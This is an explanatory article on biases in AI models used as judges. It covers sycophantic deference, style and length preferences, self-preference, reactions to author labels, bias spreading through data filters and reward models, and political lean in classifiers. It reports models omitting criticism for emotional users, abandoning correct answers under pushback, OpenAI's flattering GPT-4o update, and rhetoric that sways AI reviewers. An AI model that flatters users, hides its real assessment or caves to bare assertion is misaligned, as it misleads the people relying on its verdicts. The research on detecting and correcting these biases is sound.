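When a model had independently judged a poster to be in the wrong, its reply often left out that criticism. The rate of omission ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 3.5% for GPT-5 and none for Claude.

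The size of this gap is hard to interpret because only the independent assessment came with a request to evaluate. When a user posts a story without instructions, the model may reply with sympathy because the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for a judgement, and a reply that never mentions wrongdoing counts as an acquittal. The gap could be much smaller when an operator asks for a score.

Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. This comparison is cleaner because both replies went to the author and neither came with a request to evaluate. All seven emotions tested made models more likely to drop their criticism. Averaged over the models, loneliness raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, at 17 to 25 points. Claude's rate changed little when the emotion was in the system prompt (the operator's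 standing instructions), but rose by 16 points when users said they were distressed. Ibrahim and colleagues had found a similar effect of sadness on factual answers.

On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models more often stopped taking a position than switched from disagreement to agreement, which they seldom did. Among posts that GPT-4o had independently disagreed with, the share of replies with no position rose by 63 percentage points when the user was angry and by 58 when the user was distressed. A human reader could easily mistake such a reply for a balanced one. A model used for grading might similarly discuss an essay's theme at length without mentioning that its argument fails.

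### When someone objects to the verdict

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why models that give way easily in conversation seem to do well as judges. They suspected that the layout of the request mattered, and tested this by giving models the same opposing argument in different ways.

The researchers took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had eight models answer them and give their reasoning. They then paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model. If the original answer was wrong, they always chose a correct one to pair with it. About half the original answers were right, so abandoning the original answer was a mistake about half the time.

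In the conversational version, the model answered first, and the user then replied with the rival answer and its reasoning. In the side-by-side version, the model received the question and both answers in one message and picked the more accurate answer. Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation. GPT-4.1 did so in 36% of cases, against 27% side by side, and Llama 3.3 70B in 86%, against 57%. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini adopted the rival answer less often in conversation (38%) than side by side (46%).

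The researchers also varied the objection. The table shows how often models adopted the rival answer, in per cent, averaged over the eight models.

| How the rival answer reached the model | All cases | Own answer was right | Own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| User's reply, half the reasoning removed | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
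| User's reply, answer only, formal wording | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| Casual remark on where the two arguments diverge | 48.6 | 38.1 | 58.8 |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |

When models had the right answer, a formal objection made them give it up 16.4% of the time. Adding the rival's reasoning, which necessarily led to a wrong answer, raised that rate to 45.2%. Some of this is ordinary persuasion. In a sample of 319 cases, a separate judge model rated the rival's reasoning, on average, slightly better than the model's own when the model changed its answer and clearly worse when it didn't. Models also changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right, under every kind of objection.

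"The answer should be C" contains no argument, so persuasion can't explain why it made models abandon right answers 75.7% of the time (last row). Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual, assertive wording, but only the formal objections told the model to assess what the user had sent and consider its own earlier analysis. The gap between the two answer-only objections, 84.5% against 24.1%, may therefore come as much from that request to weigh both sides as from the formal tone. A model may also read "The answer should be C" as an instruction.

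Layout had only a modest effect on accuracy in this experiment because the objectors were right half the time. Starting from about 50% right answers, the models would end at roughly 62% with the side-by-side layout, 61% after a fully reasoned reply and 59% after the flat assertion. Authors who appeal against a grade may be right much less often. If a judge started at 90% accuracy, every author objected and the rates in the table stayed the same, its accuracy would fall to about 68% with the side-by-side layout and about 31% after the flat assertion. The real losses would probably be smaller, since the rates come from questions on which models disagreed, many of them presumably hard.

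Newer models give in to users much less on matters they can check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user push an answer three times in a row on 200 questions. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. When the facts were easy to recall, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, the rate rose with the number of clues a model had to combine to refute the user, from 6.4% for one clue to 48% for 12 or more.

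Models made most of these concessions because they did not know the answer. Among the harder puzzles, they gave way in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not solve, but in only 3.5% of conversations about those they solved reliably. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the maximum time to reason, neither adopted a wrong answer on any of the reasoning problems.

Emotional appeals and fallacies, such as citing an authority, worked no better than plain repetition. This seems to conflict with Kim and Khashabi's finding that wording matters a great deal, but the newer experiment didn't compare casual objections with formal ones. Every objection in it contained the same casual push, such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X", and some added an appeal.

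Models still endorsed the user's preferred option in 77% of conversations about personal choices, which have no right answer. The rate ranged from 39% for Grok 4.3 to nearly 100% for Gemini 3 Flash. More reasoning lowered it from 44% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.6 Luna, which stayed at about 90%. Disputes about grades can resemble questions with a right answer or questions without one. A judge can check the claim that an essay cites three sources by counting them, but it has no comparable way to check the claim that an argument deserves more credit for originality, so a confident author will probably have more influence on the second kind of dispute.

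### Laying out a grading request

These results support giving the judge the rubric and the work without saying who wrote it or what anyone thinks of it. An operator whose users submit their own writing can take the text from the submission form and drop the covering message. The operator should also remove statements about the author's mood, unless the rubric covers them.

Scoring and feedback are better as separate requests. The judge first scores an anonymous text, and then a model receives the score and the reasons for it and writes to the author. The feedback can be as kind as the operator likes without changing the score, although someone should check that it includes the criticism.

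For appeals, Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the dispute as an evaluation in a new session. The newspaper could send the judge its rubric, the letter and two assessments, and ask which assessment fits the rubric better. One would give the original 5 and its reasons, and the other the author's case for a 7. They should be labelled A and B, so that the labels don't reveal which is the author's. Repeating the comparison with A and B swapped would show whether their order matters. Asking authors to point to a passage that the judge missed would also help, because the judge can check that claim against the text.

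This layout reduces deference but doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Even with the side-by-side layout, the models in the experiment gave up right answers 31% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than it did in conversation. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, so an operator who grades essays should try both layouts on essays that people have already marked.

### Where the deference comes from

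Researchers have usually blamed preference ratings. People like agreement, the argument goes, so they pick agreeable answers, and training on their choices makes models agreeable. Sharma and colleagues tested the first half of this argument on 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then predicted the human choices with

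P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢ·φᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which answer has more of feature i, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, and people favoured truthful answers as well.

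So preference ratings do reward agreement, but that doesn't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy they cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studies this in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It applies three tests to every copy. The first measures how often a model gives up a right answer when a user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often its advice protects the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or avoiding direct guidance. The table gives the scores in per cent.

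| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
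| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The clearest rise in the models' tendency to protect the user came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase was in OLMo's agreement with opinions, and it came mostly from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. This is surprising because that stage uses no human ratings.

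The high scores after pretraining should be read with some caution. A model at that stage may drop a right answer merely because it is continuing the pattern of the conversation, not because it is trying to please the user. The researchers also filtered out some malformed output.

They then estimated a direction for sycophancy in each model, using the same kind of subtraction that gives a direction for warmth, and measured how strongly samples from each training dataset activated it. On average, the examples for supervised fine-tuning activated it about as strongly as the preference data in SmolLM3, more strongly in Tulu and less strongly in OLMo. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated the direction most in each model all came from supervised fine-tuning. Even so, in all three models the answers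 that raters preferred activated the direction more than the ones they rejected, which fits Sharma and colleagues' analysis.

The strongest objection to this study is that many of the examples came from commercial models that had already been through preference training. Human ratings could have made those models agreeable, and the small models could then have copied them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. Their results are good evidence that sycophancy can be present before a developer's own preference training starts, but much weaker evidence about where it first arose. They also tested only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on fixed sets of preference pairs. Large commercial developers may keep adding new ratings from users, and OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that this can affect sycophancy.

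### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

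OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It wrote that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is consistent with Yang, Zehr and colleagues' results, because a model can learn most of its deference from examples and still become more deferential when its developer rewards it for pleasing users.

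The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, but this was a poor check for sycophancy, since people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. It later said that decision was wrong and that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

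OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and explained too little about it in the release notes. A teacher using ChatGPT to comment on essays that week would have had little warning that its standards might have changed.

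## When a familiar style is scored as quality

A judge can favour writing that resembles its own even when it sees only a rubric and an anonymous text, and so has nobody to defer to. Suppose the newspaper receives two letters with the same argument and evidence. One is in ordinary paragraphs, and the other has a bold heading, five bullet points and a closing summary, as a chatbot's answer might. If the rubric covers only quality of argument and the judge scores the second letter higher, then *c* in the equation for a verdict is above zero.

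### How a judge could acquire a taste

The usual explanation starts with preference ratings. A reward model typically learns from pairs of answers by giving each answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Raters may have picked answers with lists because those answers were also more complete. If lists and completeness mostly occur together in the data, the ratings don't show which one the raters cared about, and a reward model can predict the ratings almost as well from the bullet points as from the content. A language model trained with that reward model then learns to write lists. When an operator asks the language model which of two people's answers is better, it may rely on the same association and rate an answer higher for its bullet points.

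The last step is plausible but hard to prove, because a model could also have learned from textbooks in pretraining that well-organised writing tends to be good writing. Reward models and prompted judges at least have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested both kinds for 12 biases and found that a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and a strong prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

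In *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges chose the more assertive of two answers about 65% of the time, the friendlier one 64%, the more heavily formatted one 61% and the wordier one 59%. But they also chose the deeper answer 65% of the time, and deep answers may often be assertive and long as well. To separate the effects of these attributes, researchers have to change one at a time.

### Recasting answers as lists

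In *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint of November 2026, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University looked for features that could explain why model judges and people disagreed about which answer was better, rather than starting from a list of known biases. Then they took cases where the judges and people agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, and counted how often a judge reversed its choice.

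EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers found the features they tested in 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch between human and model assessments, drawn from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed an average of 28.6% of verdicts across the judges, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The average was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In a separate test on new cases, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

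Some of these reversals are probably noise, since a judge can change its choice between two runs on identical text. The reversal rates for jargon and narrative structure may not be much higher than the rate from noise alone. The rate for lists is about 20 points higher than either, so noise is unlikely to explain it. A more serious worry is that a "comprehensive" list may contain more than the answer it replaced. If the rewriting added a relevant point, the judge could be right to change its verdict.

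Longer answers often contain more, so a judge's preference for length has to be compared with people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, makes this comparison with human labels and shows each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer more often than people did, by 3 to 17 points depending on how the data was broken down. Such a comparison will miss any preference that people and models share. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

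Agreement among several judges has the same weakness, which Shin and Sala (2026) try to correct in *VoirDire*. Their method makes controlled changes to surface features, records how each judge's score shifts, and uses those shifts to adjust the panel's combined score. It reduced average error by up to 26.8% on tasks with continuous scores, compared with other ways of combining judges.

### Rhetoric in AI peer review

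Scientific papers are a harder test than short answers, because a reviewer is supposed to tell good research from persuasive presentation. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They chose 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, ranging from very weak to very strong, and removed everything that identified the authors.

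GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote each paper in two opposite directions along each of six dimensions. For example, they presented the claims of novelty more assertively in one version and more cautiously in another. They were told to keep the methods, reported values and findings the same. Five models reviewed the 2,880 rewritten papers and the originals, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original paper, in points.

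| What the rewriting changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
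| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap between versions is the most useful column because a model rewrote both versions. Without the other version for comparison, a higher score for the assertive one might have shown only that a capable model had tidied up the prose. Something similar seems to have happened with the prominence of contributions, where both versions scored above the original.

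The reviewers responded mainly to how strongly a paper stated its case. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference, which suggests that models don't simply reward academic-sounding prose. These averages are modest, but emphasis on evidence changed the probability of at least a weak acceptance by an average of 13 percentage points. The largest average rise in score for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt was 0.93 points.

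It's debatable how much of this is bias. Pointing out a paper's best comparison makes the evidence easier to find, and reviewers may reasonably reward clear exposition. The rewriting models were also free to alter tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, code and file references, so some rewrites may have changed the substance. The case for bias is stronger when cautious claims lower a score, because a paper shouldn't lose marks for describing the limits of its results accurately.

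With Claude Sonnet 5 as reviewer, the weaker versions lowered a paper's average score across the six dimensions by between 0.29 and 0.37 points. With GPT-5.5, they changed it by less than 0.07 points in either direction. An author who tunes a paper for one reviewer may therefore gain nothing with another.

The strict prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make reviewers more or less sensitive to rhetoric. In the equation, *a* fell and *c* stayed roughly the same. An operator who tries to counter flattering prose by telling the judge to be tough will mostly lower everyone's marks.

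Li, Wang and colleagues also found that low scores tended to rise after a paper was rewritten and high scores tended to fall. This is probably partly chance, because each reviewer read most versions about once under each prompt. A paper that scored low by chance the first time would tend to score higher the second time even without rewriting.

### Measuring a preference for one's own answers

If a judge favours certain kinds of writing, its own answers should match that preference especially well. Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Because both rankings concern the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. Every judge favoured its own answers,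 including some whose answers ranked among the weakest.

The size of the effect varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 positions, and its sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, moved its own up by 2.22. But Terra's scoring bias was −0.75, which suggests that it marked its own answers down. One possible explanation is that Terra gives all answers low scores, including its own, but still ranks its own above the rest.

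A model that scores generously can appear to favor its own answers even if it doesn't. In Margalit, Avram and colleagues' *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models answered 420 questions and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. Most gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did. But a model that gives every answer a 9 will also score itself higher than harsher peers do, and the models did differ in generosity. Models whose answers scored well tended to be harsher judges (a correlation of −.69), so simply comparing self and peer scores may overstate self-preference in weak models and understate it in strong ones.

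Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, separated the two. He took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's final message. A safe reply would then express uncertainty or ask for the missing details. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote replies, and all four then judged all 200 of them. He fitted a model of the form

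logit P(judge j passes a reply by model m) = αₘ + βⱼ + γ·s

where αₘ is how well model m's replies do in general, βⱼ is the leniency of judge j, and s is 1 if the judge and the model come from the same provider and 0 otherwise. A positive γ means that judges favour their own provider's replies beyond what their leniency and the quality of the replies predict.

He found a positive γ. To see whether chance could explain it, he tested all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models as their "own" and got a p-value of 0.04, or about 1 in 24, the smallest value this test can give. For GPT-5.5, the preference raised the chance that a reply passed by about 10 percentage points. Leaving out each model's own judge changed which model looked safest.

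Four models are too few for much confidence in the size of the effect, and Afrasyab added this analysis after reviewers commented on the study. The deletions were also crude, since 14 of the 33 shortened conversations he checked could still be answered properly without the missing text. These flaws affect conclusions about the safety of the replies more than those about the judges, because all four judges saw the same conversations.

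In his comparison with doctors, the four model judges passed between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. Removing a model's own judge from the panel does not correct leniency that all the judges share.

### Why a judge might prefer its own answers

A judge that prefers model answers to human ones may be right. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared feedback on 90 students' short answers in introductory programming. OpenAI's o1 wrote one set and nine teaching assistants wrote the rest. Three researchers scored the feedback for qualities such as identifying a flaw without giving away the solution. One teaching assistant often wrote the best feedback, but o1's was better on average. When o1 judged the feedback, it rated its own even higher than the researchers did.

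The model's feedback can be good even if the model overrated it, so both findings can be true. But a judge that is generous to everyone would also give its own feedback higher marks than the researchers did. Showing that the model favors its own feedback therefore requires a comparison with the marks it gave the assistants' feedback.

Experts in other fields have reached similar verdicts without knowing who wrote what. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026) quotes a study by Julian Nyarko and others in which 16 law professors compared their colleagues' answers to students' questions about contracts with answers from language models. They preferred the models' answers in about 75% of comparisons. They also flagged 12.1% of the human answers as likely to mislead or hinder students, compared with 3.5% of the models' answers. A polished style could explain some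 of the preference, but it is a less obvious explanation for the difference in flagged answers.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 preferred the Claude review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged a random sample of 10 pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. If people are the standard, most of GPT-5.5's preference was justified. The uniform result is still a concern, because a judge that never prefers the human review can't help find the cases where the human did better.

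To measure self-preference separately from real quality, researchers need pairs of equally good answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, that built such pairs for 20 models. If the two answers really are equal, any consistent preference between them is bias. More capable models were no less biased than others, and by some measures they were more biased. Asking the judge to score several separate qualities in a structured way reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

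Real quality therefore can't be the whole explanation. A judge may also recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. Experimenters can hide authors' names, but Margalit and colleagues note that style may still reveal the author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that explicit knowledge of which model wrote an answer didn't account for its results, so the effect doesn't require a label. Judges may still have identified their own answers from the wording.

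A judge could also favour familiar wording without identifying the author at all. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n)·Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model writes by choosing fairly probable tokens, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. If it also tends to give higher marks to text with low perplexity, it will favour its own answers and any others worded like them.

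This explanation could also account for a judge favouring related models, because two models from one developer often learn from similar data and should assign high probability to similar wording. *PRIMEAPE* measured how much more a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges to remove preferences common to all the judges. After the subtraction, GPT-4o-mini still favoured its own answers by 10 points, and GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3 on average, though GPT-5's preference was reversed on one criterion.

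Apart from any preference for style, a judge may share the errors of the answer it is grading. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in an answer and later mark that answer correct. Margalit and colleagues found some support for this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores models received from other models correlated with their accuracy at .90, but the scores they gave themselves correlated at only .54. Differences in how generously models grade would also weaken the second correlation, so shared errors may account for only part of the gap.

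The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. An answer key helps against shared errors because the judge can check answers against it instead of relying on what it learned in training. A key does little to stop a judge from favoring familiar wording in an essay, so a judge from another developer is a better choice there. But that judge may have learned the same misconceptions from the same websites. In the 12-model experiment, the judges' scores had an average correlation of .61 with each other, and the researchers note that some of that agreement may come from shared preferences or mistakes.

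### When only the label changes

A name can influence a verdict separately from style, through what the judge has learned about the author's reputation. Margalit and colleagues had the same judges score the same answers with model names visible and hidden. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed a label that attributed each one to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. They concluded that both judges relied on such labels without acknowledging it.

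An informal experiment on code review varied the name of the model more systematically. Three open models reviewed 63 short Python programs, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. Each time, a single line named the model that had supposedly submitted the code, and the reviewing model chose whether to merge the code or test it first.

The reviewers did not always favour their own families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whenever the line included a name. This effect was smallest for OpenAI's models and, among model families, largest for Google's Gemma. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was most willing to merge code under Anthropic's names and least willing under names from its own family. An invented name also made it more willing to merge, so having a name at all had some effect. But when the experimenter translated the instructions into Polish, an invented name made Qwen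 slightly less willing.

The experiment was small, used models with their reasoning switched off, and changed the probability of merging by at most about 20 percentage points. Still, the reviewers shared no common ranking, so an operator can't apply the same correction to all of them. Leaving out the author's name has no drawback. This is easy when the operator writes the prompt, but harder when the content identifies its author, as code comments and chatbot answers sometimes do.

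### How a judge's taste spreads

When a developer uses a judge's scores to train another system, the judge's stylistic preferences can affect everything that system later selects or writes, whereas grading one essay affects one student.

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024 for training language models, is a well-known example. The company had Llama 3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, score a large sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict those scores, ran the classifier over a much larger collection, and kept the pages with a predicted score of at least 3. The classifier made it practical to apply Llama 3 70B's judgement to billions of pages that Llama had not scored.

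Such a classifier learns from many thousands of scores, so the judge's random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent preference remains. Suppose the judge adds half a point for prose that reads like a textbook (c·S = 0.5). Suppose also that half the pages read like textbooks, the other half are conversational, and merit is spread evenly from 0 to 5 in both halves. A filter with a threshold of 3 keeps the 50% of textbook-like pages with a merit of 2.5 or more, but only the 40% of conversational pages with a merit of 3 or more. Textbook-like pages then make up 56% of the filtered collection, and some of them are worse than conversational pages that the filter removed.

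One round of filtering has a modest effect in this example. But if a model trained on the filtered pages writes new ones in the same proportions, and the same judge filters those, the share rises to 61%, then to 66% after a third round. Real collections mix sources and filters, so growth is unlikely to be this regular. The calculation only shows that repeated use of one judge can turn a small preference into a large one.

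Training a model on a judge's preference ratings can spread the judge's stylistic bias more directly, because the ratings reward particular ways of writing. According to EconoTimes, the Microsoft and Yonsei researchers raised this risk. A model trained with a judge that rewards length, formality and structure may learn to produce more of all three, whether or not its answers improve.

The problem is harder to detect when a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, and the judge is that other model, a descendant of it or a member of the same family. Tech Times calls this preference leakage. The trained model has picked up some of the judge's style, so it may score higher than an equally good model trained on other text. A developer who uses the score to choose between training datasets will tend to choose the one closest to the judge's own writing.

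Outsiders have trouble checking for this because most laboratories don't disclose where their training data come from, according to Tech Times. Developers can correct the labels before training on them, but current corrections are incomplete. *Auditing the Judge* proposes an adjustment that estimates how much each feature influences a judge and subtracts that effect. It corrected about 31.8% of the changes in preference that the features had caused, so a filter or reward model trained on the adjusted labels could still learn much of the original bias.

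## How political and moral leanings enter the verdict

A judge with no stylistic bias can still lower a letter's score because of the position the letter argues for. There is plenty of evidence that language models have political leanings, but most of it concerns behaviour other than judging. For example, a model may state an opinion on rent control when asked, or may slant an article about it. Only the scores a model gives the newspaper's two letters for quality of argument show whether *d* in the equation differs from zero.

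A model's opinions, writing and verdicts may not show the same leaning. A teacher with strong views can mark fairly, and a model could call rent control debatable while always scoring a letter in favour of it higher than one against it. Evidence about a model's opinions is therefore of little use for judging its grading unless someone has measured both in the same model.

### From partisan text to a classifier's decisions

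Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured both. They further pretrained RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills gaps in sentences and can't hold a conversation, on six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and Reddit forums. They first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful.

The researchers measured each version's political leanings with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale and a social scale, both running from −10 to 10. They showed the model a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "refute" in the gap. Left-leaning text generally moved the model left, and right-leaning text moved it right. Most of these shifts were small, but text from left-leaning Reddit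 forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03.

The researchers then trained the original model and four of the partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. Any difference in their decisions therefore comes from the partisan text or from chance. On one hate-speech dataset, their overall accuracy was between 88.3% and 88.8%. The table shows the partisan versions' performance, in per cent, on hate speech against particular groups.

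| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions did better than both right-leaning ones on hate speech against Black, Muslim, Asian, Latino and LGBTQ+ people and against women. Both right-leaning versions did better only on hate speech against white people. The results for men and Christians depend on whether the text came from news or Reddit, so the pattern isn't a simple split between minorities and majorities. The differences are small, mostly 1 or 2 points, and the table has no margins of error.

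On misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Both right-leaning versions accepted a false article that quoted Donald Trump on crime, and both left-leaning versions accepted a false one that quoted Bernie Sanders on water rates. Some outlets may have supplied very few test articles. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 82.35% for the Washington Times and 96.30% for National Review, which would match 14 correct answers out of 17 and 26 out of 27.

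Performance figures like these can also hide the direction of a bias. Suppose a classifier checks 100 false and 100 true articles from each side. It flags 95 of the false and 15 of the true articles from the right, and 85 of the false and 5 of the true ones from the left. It is 90% accurate on both sides, yet it flags 20 more articles from the right. An auditor therefore needs the rates of missed cases and false alarms for each side. Unequal accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate political hostility, because a classifier may have been trained on more examples of one kind of abuse than of another.

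Feng and colleagues suggest combining classifiers with different leanings. Their combination reached 90.9% on misinformation, against 88.6% for the best partisan classifier. But combining classifiers usually raises accuracy anyway, and they did not report results for a combination of classifiers with the same leaning.

The experiment shows that partisan text can affect decisions even after task training on tens of thousands of labelled examples. An operator who prompts a chatbot to moderate posts gives it no such training, so leanings from pretraining might have more influence there. But chatbots go through instruction tuning, which RoBERTa did not, and that could weaken those leanings or add new ones.

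### Political lean in reward models

A reward model can acquire a political lean without training on partisan text. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as alike as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on human preference ratings each gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

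The raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer correct answers and statements over incorrect ones, using data that should have no politics in it. The four datasets consisted of science questions, facts about people and things in Wikipedia, questions that invite misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that language models had generated. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again had the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

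One of the two explanations Fulay and colleagues tested was that the data still contained some political content. They searched for political keywords, checked the flagged examples by hand and had GPT-3.5 check samples of 1,000. Political examples made up about 2% of the dataset on misconceptions and less than 1% of each of the others. They included 35 science questions on climate change. The reported results come from models trained without these examples.

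The other explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might penalise those words and appear to penalise right-leaning views. A simple model that uses only runs of up to three words should then show the same lean. It did on the generated truths and falsehoods, so style may explain the lean there, but it did not on the other three sets.

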